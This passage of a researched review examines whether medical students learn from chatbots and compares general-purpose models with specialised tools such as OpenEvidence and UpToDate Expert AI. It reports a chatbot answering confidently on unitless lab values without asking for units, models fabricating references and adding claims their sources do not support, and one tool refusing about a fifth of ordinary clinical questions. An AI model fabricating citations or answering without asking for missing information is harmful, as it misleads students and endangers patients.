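When the teacher asked which test results were abnormal, the ChatGPT group worked from values without units and identified a high calcium level as low. Laboratories report calcium in either millimoles per litre or milligrams per decilitre, and a level of 3.2 is clearly too high in the first unit but would be dangerously low in the second. The students contributed to the mistake by leaving out the units, and ChatGPT contributed by interpreting the values without asking for them, as a doctor would have.

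The group answered that question in two minutes, faster than the others. Four doctors who did not know which tool each group had used rated its answer 2.3 out of 5 for accuracy on average, compared with 4.3 for the guideline group and 4.0 for the UpToDate group. Two questions later, the teacher asked for the causes of high calcium, which revealed the correct reading. A student working alone would not have had that hint and might have asked ChatGPT how to treat low calcium.

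The ChatGPT group was a single team of five using an early version of the chatbot. It did about as well as the guideline group on most of the other questions, and newer models may be better at asking for missing units. But the example shows that a chatbot can give a student a wrong answer even when it has the relevant medical knowledge.

### Students who trust chatbots too little

Users can also make the mistake of rejecting correct advice. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 doctors diagnosed complex cases using their usual references, and half of the doctors could also use GPT-4. Access did not improve their performance, although GPT-4 did better on its own, according to NEJM Clinician. Those doctors must have ignored some good advice or never asked for it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors kept their own wrong answer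 in about a third of the cases where CORA was right.

Some students give up on chatbots after finding errors. One student in London stopped using ChatGPT because it was inaccurate, adding "I don't want to be learning the wrong things". This is reasonable if the student goes back to a good textbook, but less so if the alternative is an unvetted website or no explanation at all.

A student can trust a chatbot too much and too little at the same time. Someone who rejects a fifth of its answers at random will still accept most of its errors and will also reject many correct explanations. Students need to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and there is some evidence that medical students can do this when they have enough information. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial on diagnosing joint and immune diseases,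 students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone. They could not have beaten the model by copying its answers, so they must have overruled some of its mistakes or got better answers by asking their own questions.

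## Do students who study with a chatbot learn more?

Students who study with a chatbot probably learn slightly more if they use it for explanations and still do the thinking themselves. The best trial with university students found a modest gain that seemed to last a week, but a large trial in high schools found that students learned less. Most of the studies with medical students were too small, too short or too poorly controlled to settle the question.

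### Why the test has to be unaided

A student with a chatbot open can answer a question about insulin and potassium correctly without learning anything. The score measures what the student and the chatbot can do together. To find out what the student has learned, researchers need to test the student without the chatbot, preferably after a week or more, because people quickly forget much of what they have just read, and a doctor may need the fact years later.

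A small trial at Georgetown University in the US shows how different scores with and without help can be (Kalam, Masoud and colleagues, 2025, *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*). In April 2025, the researchers randomly divided 33 first-year students into three groups and gave them a ten-question quiz on their course, allowing each group to use a different resource. A week later, all the students retook the quiz without help.

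| Resource for the first quiz | Students | First quiz, with the resource | Same quiz a week later, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 10 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Google, PubMed and other websites | 12 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Lecture materials and textbooks | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |

The ChatGPT group's lead over the textbook group shrank from 3.0 points to 1.8, and the differences on the second quiz could be due to chance. Kalam and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gives no advantage in short-term retention, but their trial was too small to show that. They estimate that it had a 43% chance of detecting a difference of the size they saw, and that they would have needed 72 students for a reasonable chance.

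The trial is also weak evidence about tutoring. The students had 15 minutes to look up answers to ten questions, which is different from studying a topic. They finished the second quiz in just over two minutes on average, so they may not have tried very hard.

Most studies of tutoring by language models do not measure learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 such studies. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 reported any outcome for the learner or the task. There was especially little evidence on delayed retention.

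### Studies with medical students

In *Chatgpt vs traditional pedagogy*, Digiacomo, Orsini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 121 Italian medical students with no urology training into three groups. Each group spent 90 minutes learning about the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys and produce hormones. The first group asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) whatever questions they liked, the second attended a lecture, and the third used ChatGPT and then attended a lecture. All the students then answered 30 test questions from a specialist textbook.

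Students who had both ChatGPT and the lecture scored a median of 12, compared with 10 for those who had only ChatGPT. The lecture-only group scored about one point higher than the ChatGPT-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the paper concludes that the lecture worked better.

The paper also concludes that ChatGPT "loses its potential" when students lack background knowledge. The trial didn't test this, because the combined group used ChatGPT before the lecture, when they knew as little as everyone else. The lecture may then have filled gaps or corrected mistakes. The best group got only 40% of the questions right, and the researchers did not retest anyone later.

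*Integrating ChatGPT in Orthopedic Education for Medical Undergraduates* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Jinan University in China with results more favourable to ChatGPT. In April 2023 the researchers recruited 129 third-year students for a one-week orthopaedics course, then randomly assigned them to spend a week reviewing the material with either GPT-4 or the ordinary internet. On a 214-question test, the ChatGPT group averaged 141.2 correct answers (66%) and the internet group 130.8 (61%). The difference was only just statistically significant, and 19 students dropped out.

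GPT-4 answered only 70.6% of 1,051 orthopaedics questions correctly. Students can apparently benefit from a tutor that is often wrong, at least when they have just taken a course on the subject.

The ChatGPT group also did better in two of five end-of-term exams: surgery, and obstetrics and gynaecology. Neither difference would be significant after a standard correction for comparing five exams. Everyone in that group also kept using chatbots after the trial, so the exams don't show how well they remembered what they had learned in April, although Gan and colleagues present the results as a long-term effect.

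The most impressive figures come from a weaker study. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* (Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues, 2026), second-year students in India studied one family of antibiotics, aminoglycosides, with textbooks. At least a month later, they studied another, quinolones, with ChatGPT, Gemini or NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies. Each session included a 15-minute lecture and an hour of self-study. The short-answer tests were worth 30 marks.

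| When tested | Aminoglycosides, with textbooks | Quinolones, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before studying | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Straight afterwards | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| One week later | 12.5 | 19.2 |
| One month later | 7.8 | 15.5 |

After a month, the students had forgotten nearly everything they had learned from the textbooks, but less than half of what they had learned with AI. AI may not have caused this large difference. The study was not randomised, and every student used textbooks first, then AI for different drugs. Quinolones, which they studied with AI, may be easier to remember, and by the second session the students had more practice with this kind of test.

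Some students may also have revised between tests. The researchers didn't restrict or record AI use during that time. The spread of the quinolone scores almost doubled between the first test after studying and the last, which would be expected if only some students had looked at the material again. Padmavathi and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and say their results don't establish that AI caused the improvement.

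In *Integrating ChatGPT into knowledge-retrieval tutorials in undergraduate medical education*, Daniel, Nivethitha and colleagues (2026) tested a much more structured use of GPT-4 with 253 third-year students, also in India. The students used retrieval practice, which means recalling what they had learned instead of rereading it. In four weekly sessions, they answered difficult questions and justified their answers before getting ChatGPT's feedback, while teachers watched for errors. Their average score rose by 2.37 points after the sessions, and three months later it was 3.65 points above the starting level.

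It isn't clear how large these gains are. The abstract reports a rise from 12.8 to 15.2 on a 20-point scale, which would be more than two extra questions right. The results table has scores of 61.8 and 64.1, which look like percentages. If they are, the gain was less than half a question on a 20-question test.

The study was not randomised either, and all the students took part in the sessions, with half starting a week later. No group did retrieval practice without ChatGPT, so the study can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the practice, which improves memory by itself. Scores also kept rising in the month after the sessions ended, when students would normally start to forget, so other teaching or familiarity with the tests may have contributed.

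The Jinan trial is therefore the best of these five studies, but it tested students immediately after the week of review, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

### A stronger trial with other subjects

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a better-controlled trial, run at Middlebury College in the US in spring 2025. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay on it. All the students could use the web. About half, chosen at random, could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o open on their screens.

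Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, also without help. They had not known these tests were coming, and none reported studying for them.

On the first test, students without access to AI averaged 56.3%, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, students without access averaged 50.0% and the difference was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). About 30% of the students with access never used the ChatGPT account, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Contractor and Reyes estimate it at 10.4 points on the first test and 5.5 a week later.

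The first result may be too high because some students cheated. At the end of the trial, more students in the AI group admitted to using forbidden help on the first test. Excluding all those who admitted it cut the estimated gain by nearly half. Nobody admitted cheating in the second session, so the smaller gain in that session is more trustworthy, though less certain statistically.

The students were poor judges of how much AI helps. Those without access guessed that AI would have raised their second-session score by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Those with access guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the actual effect. Surveys in which students report that chatbots improve their understanding are therefore weak evidence of learning.

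The two groups also studied for almost the same time on average, and most students used the full 35 minutes. At home, students may use a chatbot to finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed records from ALEKS, a commercial platform for learning maths, and concluded that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. This was not an experiment, and four of the authors work for the company that owns ALEKS. But if students at home do save time this way, they could learn more per hour with a chatbot and still learn less over a term.

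### Explaining or doing the work

Contractor and Reyes also had a research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and note whether it had helped with the work, for example by explaining concepts, or done it for them, usually by drafting the essay. The table compares these students with those who had no access to AI. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of 0.2 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

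| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First test | First essay, with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained or commented | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Did some of both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Did the work | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT explain things kept most of their advantage on the test. Students who had it do the work handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later.

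This fits common sense, but the evidence is weak. Only seven students delegated all the work, and they chose to do so. They spent about 15% less time on the task than the students who asked for explanations, so they may have been less interested and might have learned less with a textbook too. The drop in their essay scores is unsurprising, because a detector classed 86% of the text in their first essays as AI-generated. The test better measures what they knew, but their result a week later could be due to chance.

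Experiments that steer randomly chosen students towards one kind of use are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six, in various subjects. In four, students scored higher on later tests if the researchers had steered them towards learning with the tool, for example by making it withhold answers or requiring students to take notes. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

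### When access to AI made students worse

The best-known evidence of harm is a trial by Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (PNAS, 2025). Turkish high-school students practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. They then took an exam without help.

Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more of the practice problems but did worse in the exam than those who had practised without AI. Contractor and Reyes put the loss at 0.19 standard deviations, or about five marks out of 100, in a sample of 839 students. Students with the hint-giving version did about as well as those without AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the safeguards therefore reduced the harm, and that this should not count as a gain in learning.

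The tasks probably explain much of the difference between this trial and the one at Middlebury. A maths exercise has an answer that a student can copy, and copying it removes the practice. The Middlebury students had to make sense of a new topic, so a good explanation helped them, but they still had to work to understand it. They also knew that a test would follow, and each correct answer improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

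When medical students ask a chatbot why potassium falls during insulin treatment, they are doing something closer to the Middlebury task than to the Turkish one. The reverse is true when they paste questions from a question bank into ChatGPT and read the answers. The Kent student had at least attempted the PassMedicine questions before asking ChatGPT about the ones they got wrong.

On average, studying with AI seems to improve learning. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier randomised trials, including Bastani's, that compared AI with no AI and ended with an unaided test. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Some of these trials used restricted or purpose-built tutors, so the average is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary chatbots.

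Four of the 14 involved medical or dental students. One was the Jinan trial. In another, 187 dental students in Wuhan did better on a virtual-reality test of operating skills after a week with training videos and GPT-3.5 than after a week with the videos alone. In Cyprus, 70 dental students completed an assignment and then took a surprise exam. Those who had used ChatGPT for the assignment scored higher than those who had searched the literature. A trial with 77 medical interns at Sun Yat-sen University in China found no difference between ChatGPT-assisted and ordinary bedside teaching, but both groups scored close to full marks, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

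### Offloading and never-skilling

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for letting a tool do thinking that a person would otherwise do. This is often sensible, as when a doctor uses a calculator to work out a dose, but it becomes a problem in training when the student needs to practise that thinking. For example, a student who asks ChatGPT for the possible causes of a patient's breathlessness may get a better list than they would have written, but they get no practice at a skill every doctor needs. They would get that practice by writing the list themselves and then checking it. Many of the ChatGPT users in the US survey had asked it for such lists.

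Students in Padmavathi and colleagues' study described something similar in group discussions. Some who retained little had copied the AI's answers or only read them. Others who retained more had asked many follow-up questions, and one said that this "became active learning". Only 18 students took part in these discussions, and more motivated students may both ask more questions and remember more.

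Never-skilling means that a student fails to learn a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from deskilling, in which doctors lose a skill they already have, and from mis-skilling, in which people learn something wrong by accepting AI errors.

There is some direct evidence that using AI can erode skills. The website Human-AI Coevolution summarises a review that cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors found a type of growth that can become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations before they started working with AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. It also involved experienced doctors and software that analyses images, so it is weak evidence about students and chatbots.

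The evidence for never-skilling is much thinner. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, which discusses a *Nature Medicine* article on the subject, Monnerat writes that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking. *Flight rules for clinical AI* refers to growing evidence that people learn less deeply with AI tools than through self-directed study. That claim is too sweeping, since the students with AI at Jinan and Middlebury learned slightly more than those without it.

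High rates of chatbot use don't show whether students learn more, either. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* lists several surveys in which most medical students used AI, and warns against treating them as direct evidence of dependence or poor clinical reasoning. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* followed medical students at three Chinese universities for twelve months, but it may not help answer the question because the students were using hospital systems, under supervision, to read scans and support decisions.

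The fear that chatbots harm learning may turn out to be exaggerated. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that it superficially resembles earlier moral panics about new technology. But a chatbot can attempt almost any written task in a medical degree, whereas a calculator takes over one narrow skill. Researchers have shown that unrestricted access to chatbots can lower later scores in school maths, but not that medical students who use them become worse doctors. To find out, researchers would have to follow students for years and test their clinical reasoning without AI, ideally with real or simulated patients.

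### Do students learn the chatbot's mistakes?

Students can score higher on average and still learn more false statements. Suppose a course covers 100 facts. Students with a textbook learn 55 of them correctly and believe something false about one. Students with a chatbot learn 60 correctly and believe something false about four. The chatbot group would score five points higher in an exam despite having three more false beliefs. In medicine, false beliefs can be worse than gaps, because a doctor who knows they don't know a dose will look it up.

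The trials with medical students were not designed to detect whether students learned false information from a chatbot. The Italian trial and Padmavathi and colleagues' study both gave zero for a wrong answer and for a blank. Padmavathi and colleagues did not check what the AI tools had told the students, and they acknowledge that some of the retained knowledge may have been inaccurate. Gan and colleagues recorded GPT-4's answers to more than 1,000 questions, about 30% of which were wrong, so a first step would be to compare those errors with the students' own mistakes. Teng and colleagues' trial of misleading explanations measured whether students followed bad advice while they could see it, not whether they still believed it a week later.

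A better trial could work like this:

1. Researchers put several hundred typical student questions to a current chatbot, and specialists identify the ones it often gets wrong.
2. Each student studies some topics with the chatbot and others with a textbook, with chance deciding which. The topics include some that the chatbot explains well and some that it tends to get wrong.
3. The researchers save the conversations, so they know which false statements each student read.
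4. A week later, the students take an unaided test in which the wrong options include the chatbot's usual mistakes. They also rate their confidence in each answer.

For example, if the chatbot tended to describe the effect of insulin backwards, one question might ask what happens to potassium in the blood when treatment starts. Suppose 10% of the students who used a textbook for this topic answered that it rises, compared with 20% of those who used the chatbot. That would suggest the chatbot had taught the mistake to about one student in ten. The researchers would need about 200 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a single question, but fewer if they asked each student several such questions.

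The researchers would have to correct the mistakes afterwards, ideally on the same day as the test. This would make it hard to study whether false beliefs last for months, because few ethics committees would let medical students stay misinformed about a treatment for that long. A longer follow-up could use mistakes that would not affect patients, such as the wrong chromosome for a gene.

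## Are specialised medical tools safer tutors?

Specialised medical tools are probably safer than general-purpose chatbots for looking up how to treat a patient. There is very little evidence on whether they teach better, because researchers have mostly tested them as reference works for doctors.

### The case for a smaller library

A specialised tool also runs on a language model, but it searches a library its maker has chosen. OpenEvidence searches peer-reviewed medical research, UpToDate Expert AI belongs to the medical reference site UpToDate, and AMBOSS uses material that clinicians and medical educators have prepared. A student who asks one of them how to replace potassium in diabetic ketoacidosis should therefore get an answer drawn from a guideline or a review article, whereas a general-purpose chatbot might use a blog.

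The tool shows its references with the answer, and it can refuse to answer when its library has nothing relevant. In principle, this removes invented references and guesses, two of the main dangers of a general-purpose chatbot.

OpenEvidence's references do seem to exist. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that the tool gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, whereas ChatGPT-5 fabricated about 7% of its references in the orthopaedic test. But the OpenEvidence study did not test whether the cited papers supported the tool's claims, and with about 33 citations per prompt, few students would check this themselves.

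Access to good sources doesn't guarantee a reliable answer either. When researchers gave general-purpose models the correct guidelines, the models often added details that the passages they quoted did not support.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

In December 2025, Vishwanath and colleagues reported that general-purpose models did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on MedQA and HealthBench. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version on 12 June 2026, with newer models and a new stage in which doctors rated answers to real questions. The general-purpose models had web search turned on.

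The table combines the test scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* with the doctors' average ratings from the journal's *Peer Review File* for the study.

| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 conversations) | Doctors' rating (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
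| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI search summaries | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence. The gaps on HealthBench were much larger, but OpenAI created that test, and general-purpose models graded the answers.

The doctors' ratings are the most useful part of the study. The researchers took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's own version of GPT during their work. Twelve US doctors scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. Three doctors rated each answer. All 12 ranked the general-purpose models above the specialised tools, which did about as well as the free summaries in Google's search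 results.

The gaps were modest, from 0.28 points between Claude and OpenEvidence to 0.45 between Gemini and UpToDate. Doctors often scored the same answer differently, usually by one point, so the averages are more reliable than the ratings of individual answers.

The doctors also marked any answer that was harmful or contained a hallucination, and the systems did not differ significantly on either count. This doesn't prove that they were equally safe, because 100 questions are too few to reveal a modest difference in rare errors. The comments doctors left on low scores hint at such a difference. Twelve described an OpenEvidence answer that left out something critical to safety, compared with two to four for each general-purpose model. Comments reporting factual errors were about as common for OpenEvidence (four) as for GPT-5.2 and Claude (three each). However, the comments were optional,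 and the researchers sorted them into categories only afterwards.

OpenEvidence had the lowest score for clarity, 2.84, which the researchers saw as a weakness in communication rather than knowledge. An unclear answer would probably trouble a student more than a specialist. But the scoring guide reserved top marks for answers that were exceptionally clear and "skimmable", and a beginner may not be able to learn from an answer that a busy doctor can skim.

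UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models. The refusals probably lowered its rating of 3.17. If the doctors gave every refusal the minimum score of 1, the answers it did give averaged about 3.7 ((3.17 − 0.19) ÷ 0.81), level with the best general-purpose model. A refusal may be better for a student than a guess, but a student who gets no answer to about one question in five will probably go back to ChatGPT.

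The study did not compare the quality of citations, which is one of the main reasons to choose a specialised tool. It also did not measure learning, so it can't show which tool would be the better tutor.

### Objections and replies

One of the journal's two reviewers initially thought the study had fundamental flaws. In the first version, an OpenAI model was the only grader on a test made by OpenAI, and another OpenAI model got the top score. Vishwanath and colleagues then switched to a panel of three models from different companies and added the doctors' ratings. The reviewer still objected that general-purpose models were grading each other, and the researchers agreed to treat the doctors' ratings as the main evidence.

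The reviewer also objected that the researchers typed questions into the specialised tools' websites but reached the general-purpose models through developer interfaces, which can produce different answers. The researchers replied that the specialised tools offered no such interface. That is a reasonable defence, but the study still tested ChatGPT's underlying model and not the product that students use.

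The timing may also have favoured the general-purpose models. The researchers ran them all in February 2026 but collected the specialised tools' MedQA and HealthBench answers between September and November 2025. They questioned the specialised tools again in February for the stage that doctors rated, so the gap does not affect those ratings.

In the final round, the reviewer asked about cost, speed and citation quality. The researchers added that OpenEvidence was free to verified US clinicians and carried advertising, while an individual subscription that included UpToDate Expert AI cost about $699 a year. They left comparisons of speed and citation quality to future work.

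The companies were much harsher. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Its main scientific complaint, made in a post that Kucharski discusses in *Benchmark bickering*, was that the general-purpose models had probably seen the public test questions during training, a problem known as contamination. The complaint is fair for MedQA and HealthBench, but contamination can't explain the doctors' ratings, because the 100 hospital questions had never been public.

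OpenEvidence also criticised the researchers for not explaining how they chose those questions, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, said that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance" and that the study's conclusions went too far. UpToDate pointed out in a statement that outsiders could not reproduce the sample. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some example questions, but not the full set.

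The most serious accusation was a conflict of interest. OpenEvidence claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the researchers stood by their results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and their institution required. The public statements don't settle the dispute. A conflict of interest would be a reason to repeat the study, but it wouldn't show that 12 blinded doctors had scored the answers wrongly.

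Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, told Spichak that the hospital questions were the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi added that general-purpose models are more fluent and conversational, which would help them in overall ratings. This advantage matters if fluent writing makes errors harder to notice.

### The study that favoured OpenEvidence

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* study came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Before the end of the month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. It used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. For each question, doctors in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them. The general-purpose models again had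 web search on.

The main measure was the "win difference", the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. If doctors prefer a system's answer in 45 of 100 comparisons, prefer the other answer in 20 and rate the rest equal, its win difference is 25 percentage points.

| System | Accuracy | Usefulness for care | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
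| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

These figures measure which answers doctors preferred, not how many were correct. Length also affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its accuracy score rose to +2.1 when it wrote the longer one.

The source-quality result is weaker than it looks because the doctors in the main analysis saw each answer without its citations. OpenEvidence's lead grew to 59.3 points among doctors who did see them. But half of all ratings took about two minutes or less, which is too little time to read two answers and check whether their sources support them.

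OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors whom OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was 33.8 points among doctors who had an account with it and 22.6 points among those who didn't, so user loyalty can't explain the whole lead.

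Each study took its real questions from people who were already using one kind of system, and that kind did better. Oermann told Palmer that the hospital's doctors tended to ask short questions, while those in Feng and colleagues' study were far longer. But the choice of questions can't fully explain the results. Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and doctors again preferred OpenEvidence, by 14.1 points for accuracy. OpenEvidence had done badly on HealthBench in the *Nature Medicine* study, where AI models graded each answer against a checklist, so the method of grading seems to matter too.

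According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence has since announced that its newer model answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, while three general-purpose models scored 99.1% to 99.7%, or two to six questions fewer. OpenEvidence warned that such tests measure a model working alone, whereas doctors use its product to support their own judgement. The company had already criticised the use of MedQA in June.

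### Harmful errors

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that specialised tools are safer. The researchers adapted 100 Stanford cases in which family doctors and other generalists had asked specialists for advice, and added ten variants of each. None of the questions came from OpenEvidence or a chatbot. Specialists and other doctors rated more than 4,000 possible actions by how much a patient might suffer if a doctor wrongly took or omitted them.

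In the July 2026 version, the researchers tested the specialised tools OpenEvidence, AMBOSS, Doximity and Glass Health. According to Palmer, these tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. The researchers did not test UpToDate Expert AI.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an essential test. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if an answer only implied it. The grader and the models that suggested the possible actions were all general-purpose models. Any resulting bias probably favoured the general-purpose models, which makes the specialised tools' lead more convincing.

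General-purpose models did better when the researchers asked for complete recommendations, while the specialised tools did slightly worse. This suggests that part of the specialised tools' advantage comes from instructions their makers have already written. However, the specialised tools still performed better as a group under every set of instructions.

The researchers also typed some of the cases into the products by hand. Wherever they could compare the two methods, this gave worse results than the developer interface. The tests took place at different times, so the products may have changed in between. Even so, students using the ordinary websites may not get the low error rates that the study reports.

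These results concern advice about patients, not explanations for students. A student who asks how insulin lowers potassium doesn't need a complete treatment plan, and an omission that could harm a patient might be a sensible simplification in a first lesson.

### Restricting a general-purpose tool to good sources

If specialised tools do better because of the library they search, a general-purpose tool should improve when it can search only good sources. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested this in March 2025 by asking three versions of Perplexity 130 questions based on the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines. Each version answered every question four times with access to the whole web and four times with access to only the academy's website and its journals' site. Two neurologists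 rated the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong, without knowing which system had produced them.

| System | Correct, whole web | Correct, two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Perplexity Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Perplexity Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, got 82% right, so restricting the general-purpose tool's web search brought it at least level without further training. The weakest version gained most, 18 percentage points, while the other two gained 8. When the weakest version searched the whole web, using a news site, blog or general health page halved its odds of a better rating. The strongest version's accuracy did not depend significantly on the type of source, perhaps because it was better at ignoring poor ones.

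The gain is probably close to the maximum, because the researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines and then sent the models to the sites that published those guidelines. A student rarely knows in advance which site has the answer, and a search that is too narrow could miss it. For the two stronger versions, the restriction mostly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones and hardly changed the share of wrong answers.

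Good sources help less when a student has to apply them. All three versions of Perplexity did better on factual questions than on cases, with or without the restriction. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (2025) found the same pattern in an earlier test on neurology guidelines. Retrieval raised accuracy in that test, but some answers were still potentially harmful.

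### Which tools explain their answers better?

In the comparison closest to tutoring, which comes from urology, the specialised tool did worst. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Claude, and AMBOSS on the European Board of Urology*, Eldaneen, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave the three tools 200 questions from a workbook for trainee urologists in December 2025. They asked each tool for an answer and a brief explanation, and two urologists assessed both.

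| | ChatGPT | Claude | AMBOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 85.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Explanation consistent with the answer | 95% | 88% | 76% |
| High rating for factual accuracy and fit with guidelines | 93% | 80% | 75% |
| Low rating for ruling out the other options | 10.5% | 10% | 61.5% |

The differences in correct answers could be due to chance, but the differences in consistency were significant. AMBOSS often gave the right answer without explaining why the other options were wrong. For example, a question might ask which drug to avoid in a patient with asthma. A student who learns only that the answer is propranolol, a non-selective beta-blocker, may not be able to answer the next question, because that also requires knowing why the other drugs listed are safer.

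This is a surprising weakness in a product for medical education. The request for a brief explanation may have affected AMBOSS more than the others, and a student could ask it to go through each option. The tools also answered each question only once, and the paper reports no blinding of the two urologists. It lists ChatGPT's model as GPT-4.0, which was already old by December 2025, and its version of Claude is no longer current. Eldaneen and colleagues suggest using AMBOSS to revise facts and the general-purpose chatbots to practise exam reasoning. That fits their results, but they did not test whether anyone learned more this way.

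### Tutors built for teaching

OpenEvidence and UpToDate are reference tools for clinicians, so it may be unfair to judge them as tutors. Some universities have built their own tutors, but the evidence for these is also limited.

In *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education*, Ng, Siu and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot they had built, Lenny AI, with 20 first-year students at King's College London in 2024. It ran on GPT-4o without retrieval. The researchers instructed it to use formal medical terms, keep answers to about 150 words, organise them in tables and lists, and add a short memory aid.

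Each student did one 20-minute task with Lenny and one with textbook extracts and ordinary web searches, in random order. One task covered the nerves of the arm and the other the nerves of the leg. Students found Lenny clearer, more engaging and easier to use, but did not score significantly higher with it. In discussions afterwards, they said Lenny helped them get facts faster but gave them little help with deeper reasoning.

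With ten questions per task and ten students in each group, the trial could have detected only a large difference. It also did not test students unaided. Still, it gives another reason not to judge a tutor by how much students like it.

*MedTutor*, a system from Yale designed for doctors training in radiology, uses retrieval for teaching (Jang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026). It takes a report on a patient's scan, picks out the main findings and searches a radiology textbook and two databases of research papers. A language model then writes a short lesson and multiple-choice questions about the case. The design is promising because the lesson starts from a patient the trainee has just seen.

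Three radiologists assessed the teaching material it produced with two different models. They gave the lessons an average of about 3.8 out of 5 and the questions 3.1 or 3.5, depending on the model. They rated the retrieved papers lower, at 2.88 for relevance to the case, while four AI graders gave the same papers an average of 4.20. An automatic check would therefore have missed much of the problem. A real paper about the wrong aspect of a disease can easily mislead a trainee who doesn't yet know which aspect matters.

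Jang and colleagues did not test the system with trainees. The radiologists' ratings show that it can produce reasonable teaching material, but not that anyone learns more from it than from a textbook.

### Do ready-made answers teach reasoning?

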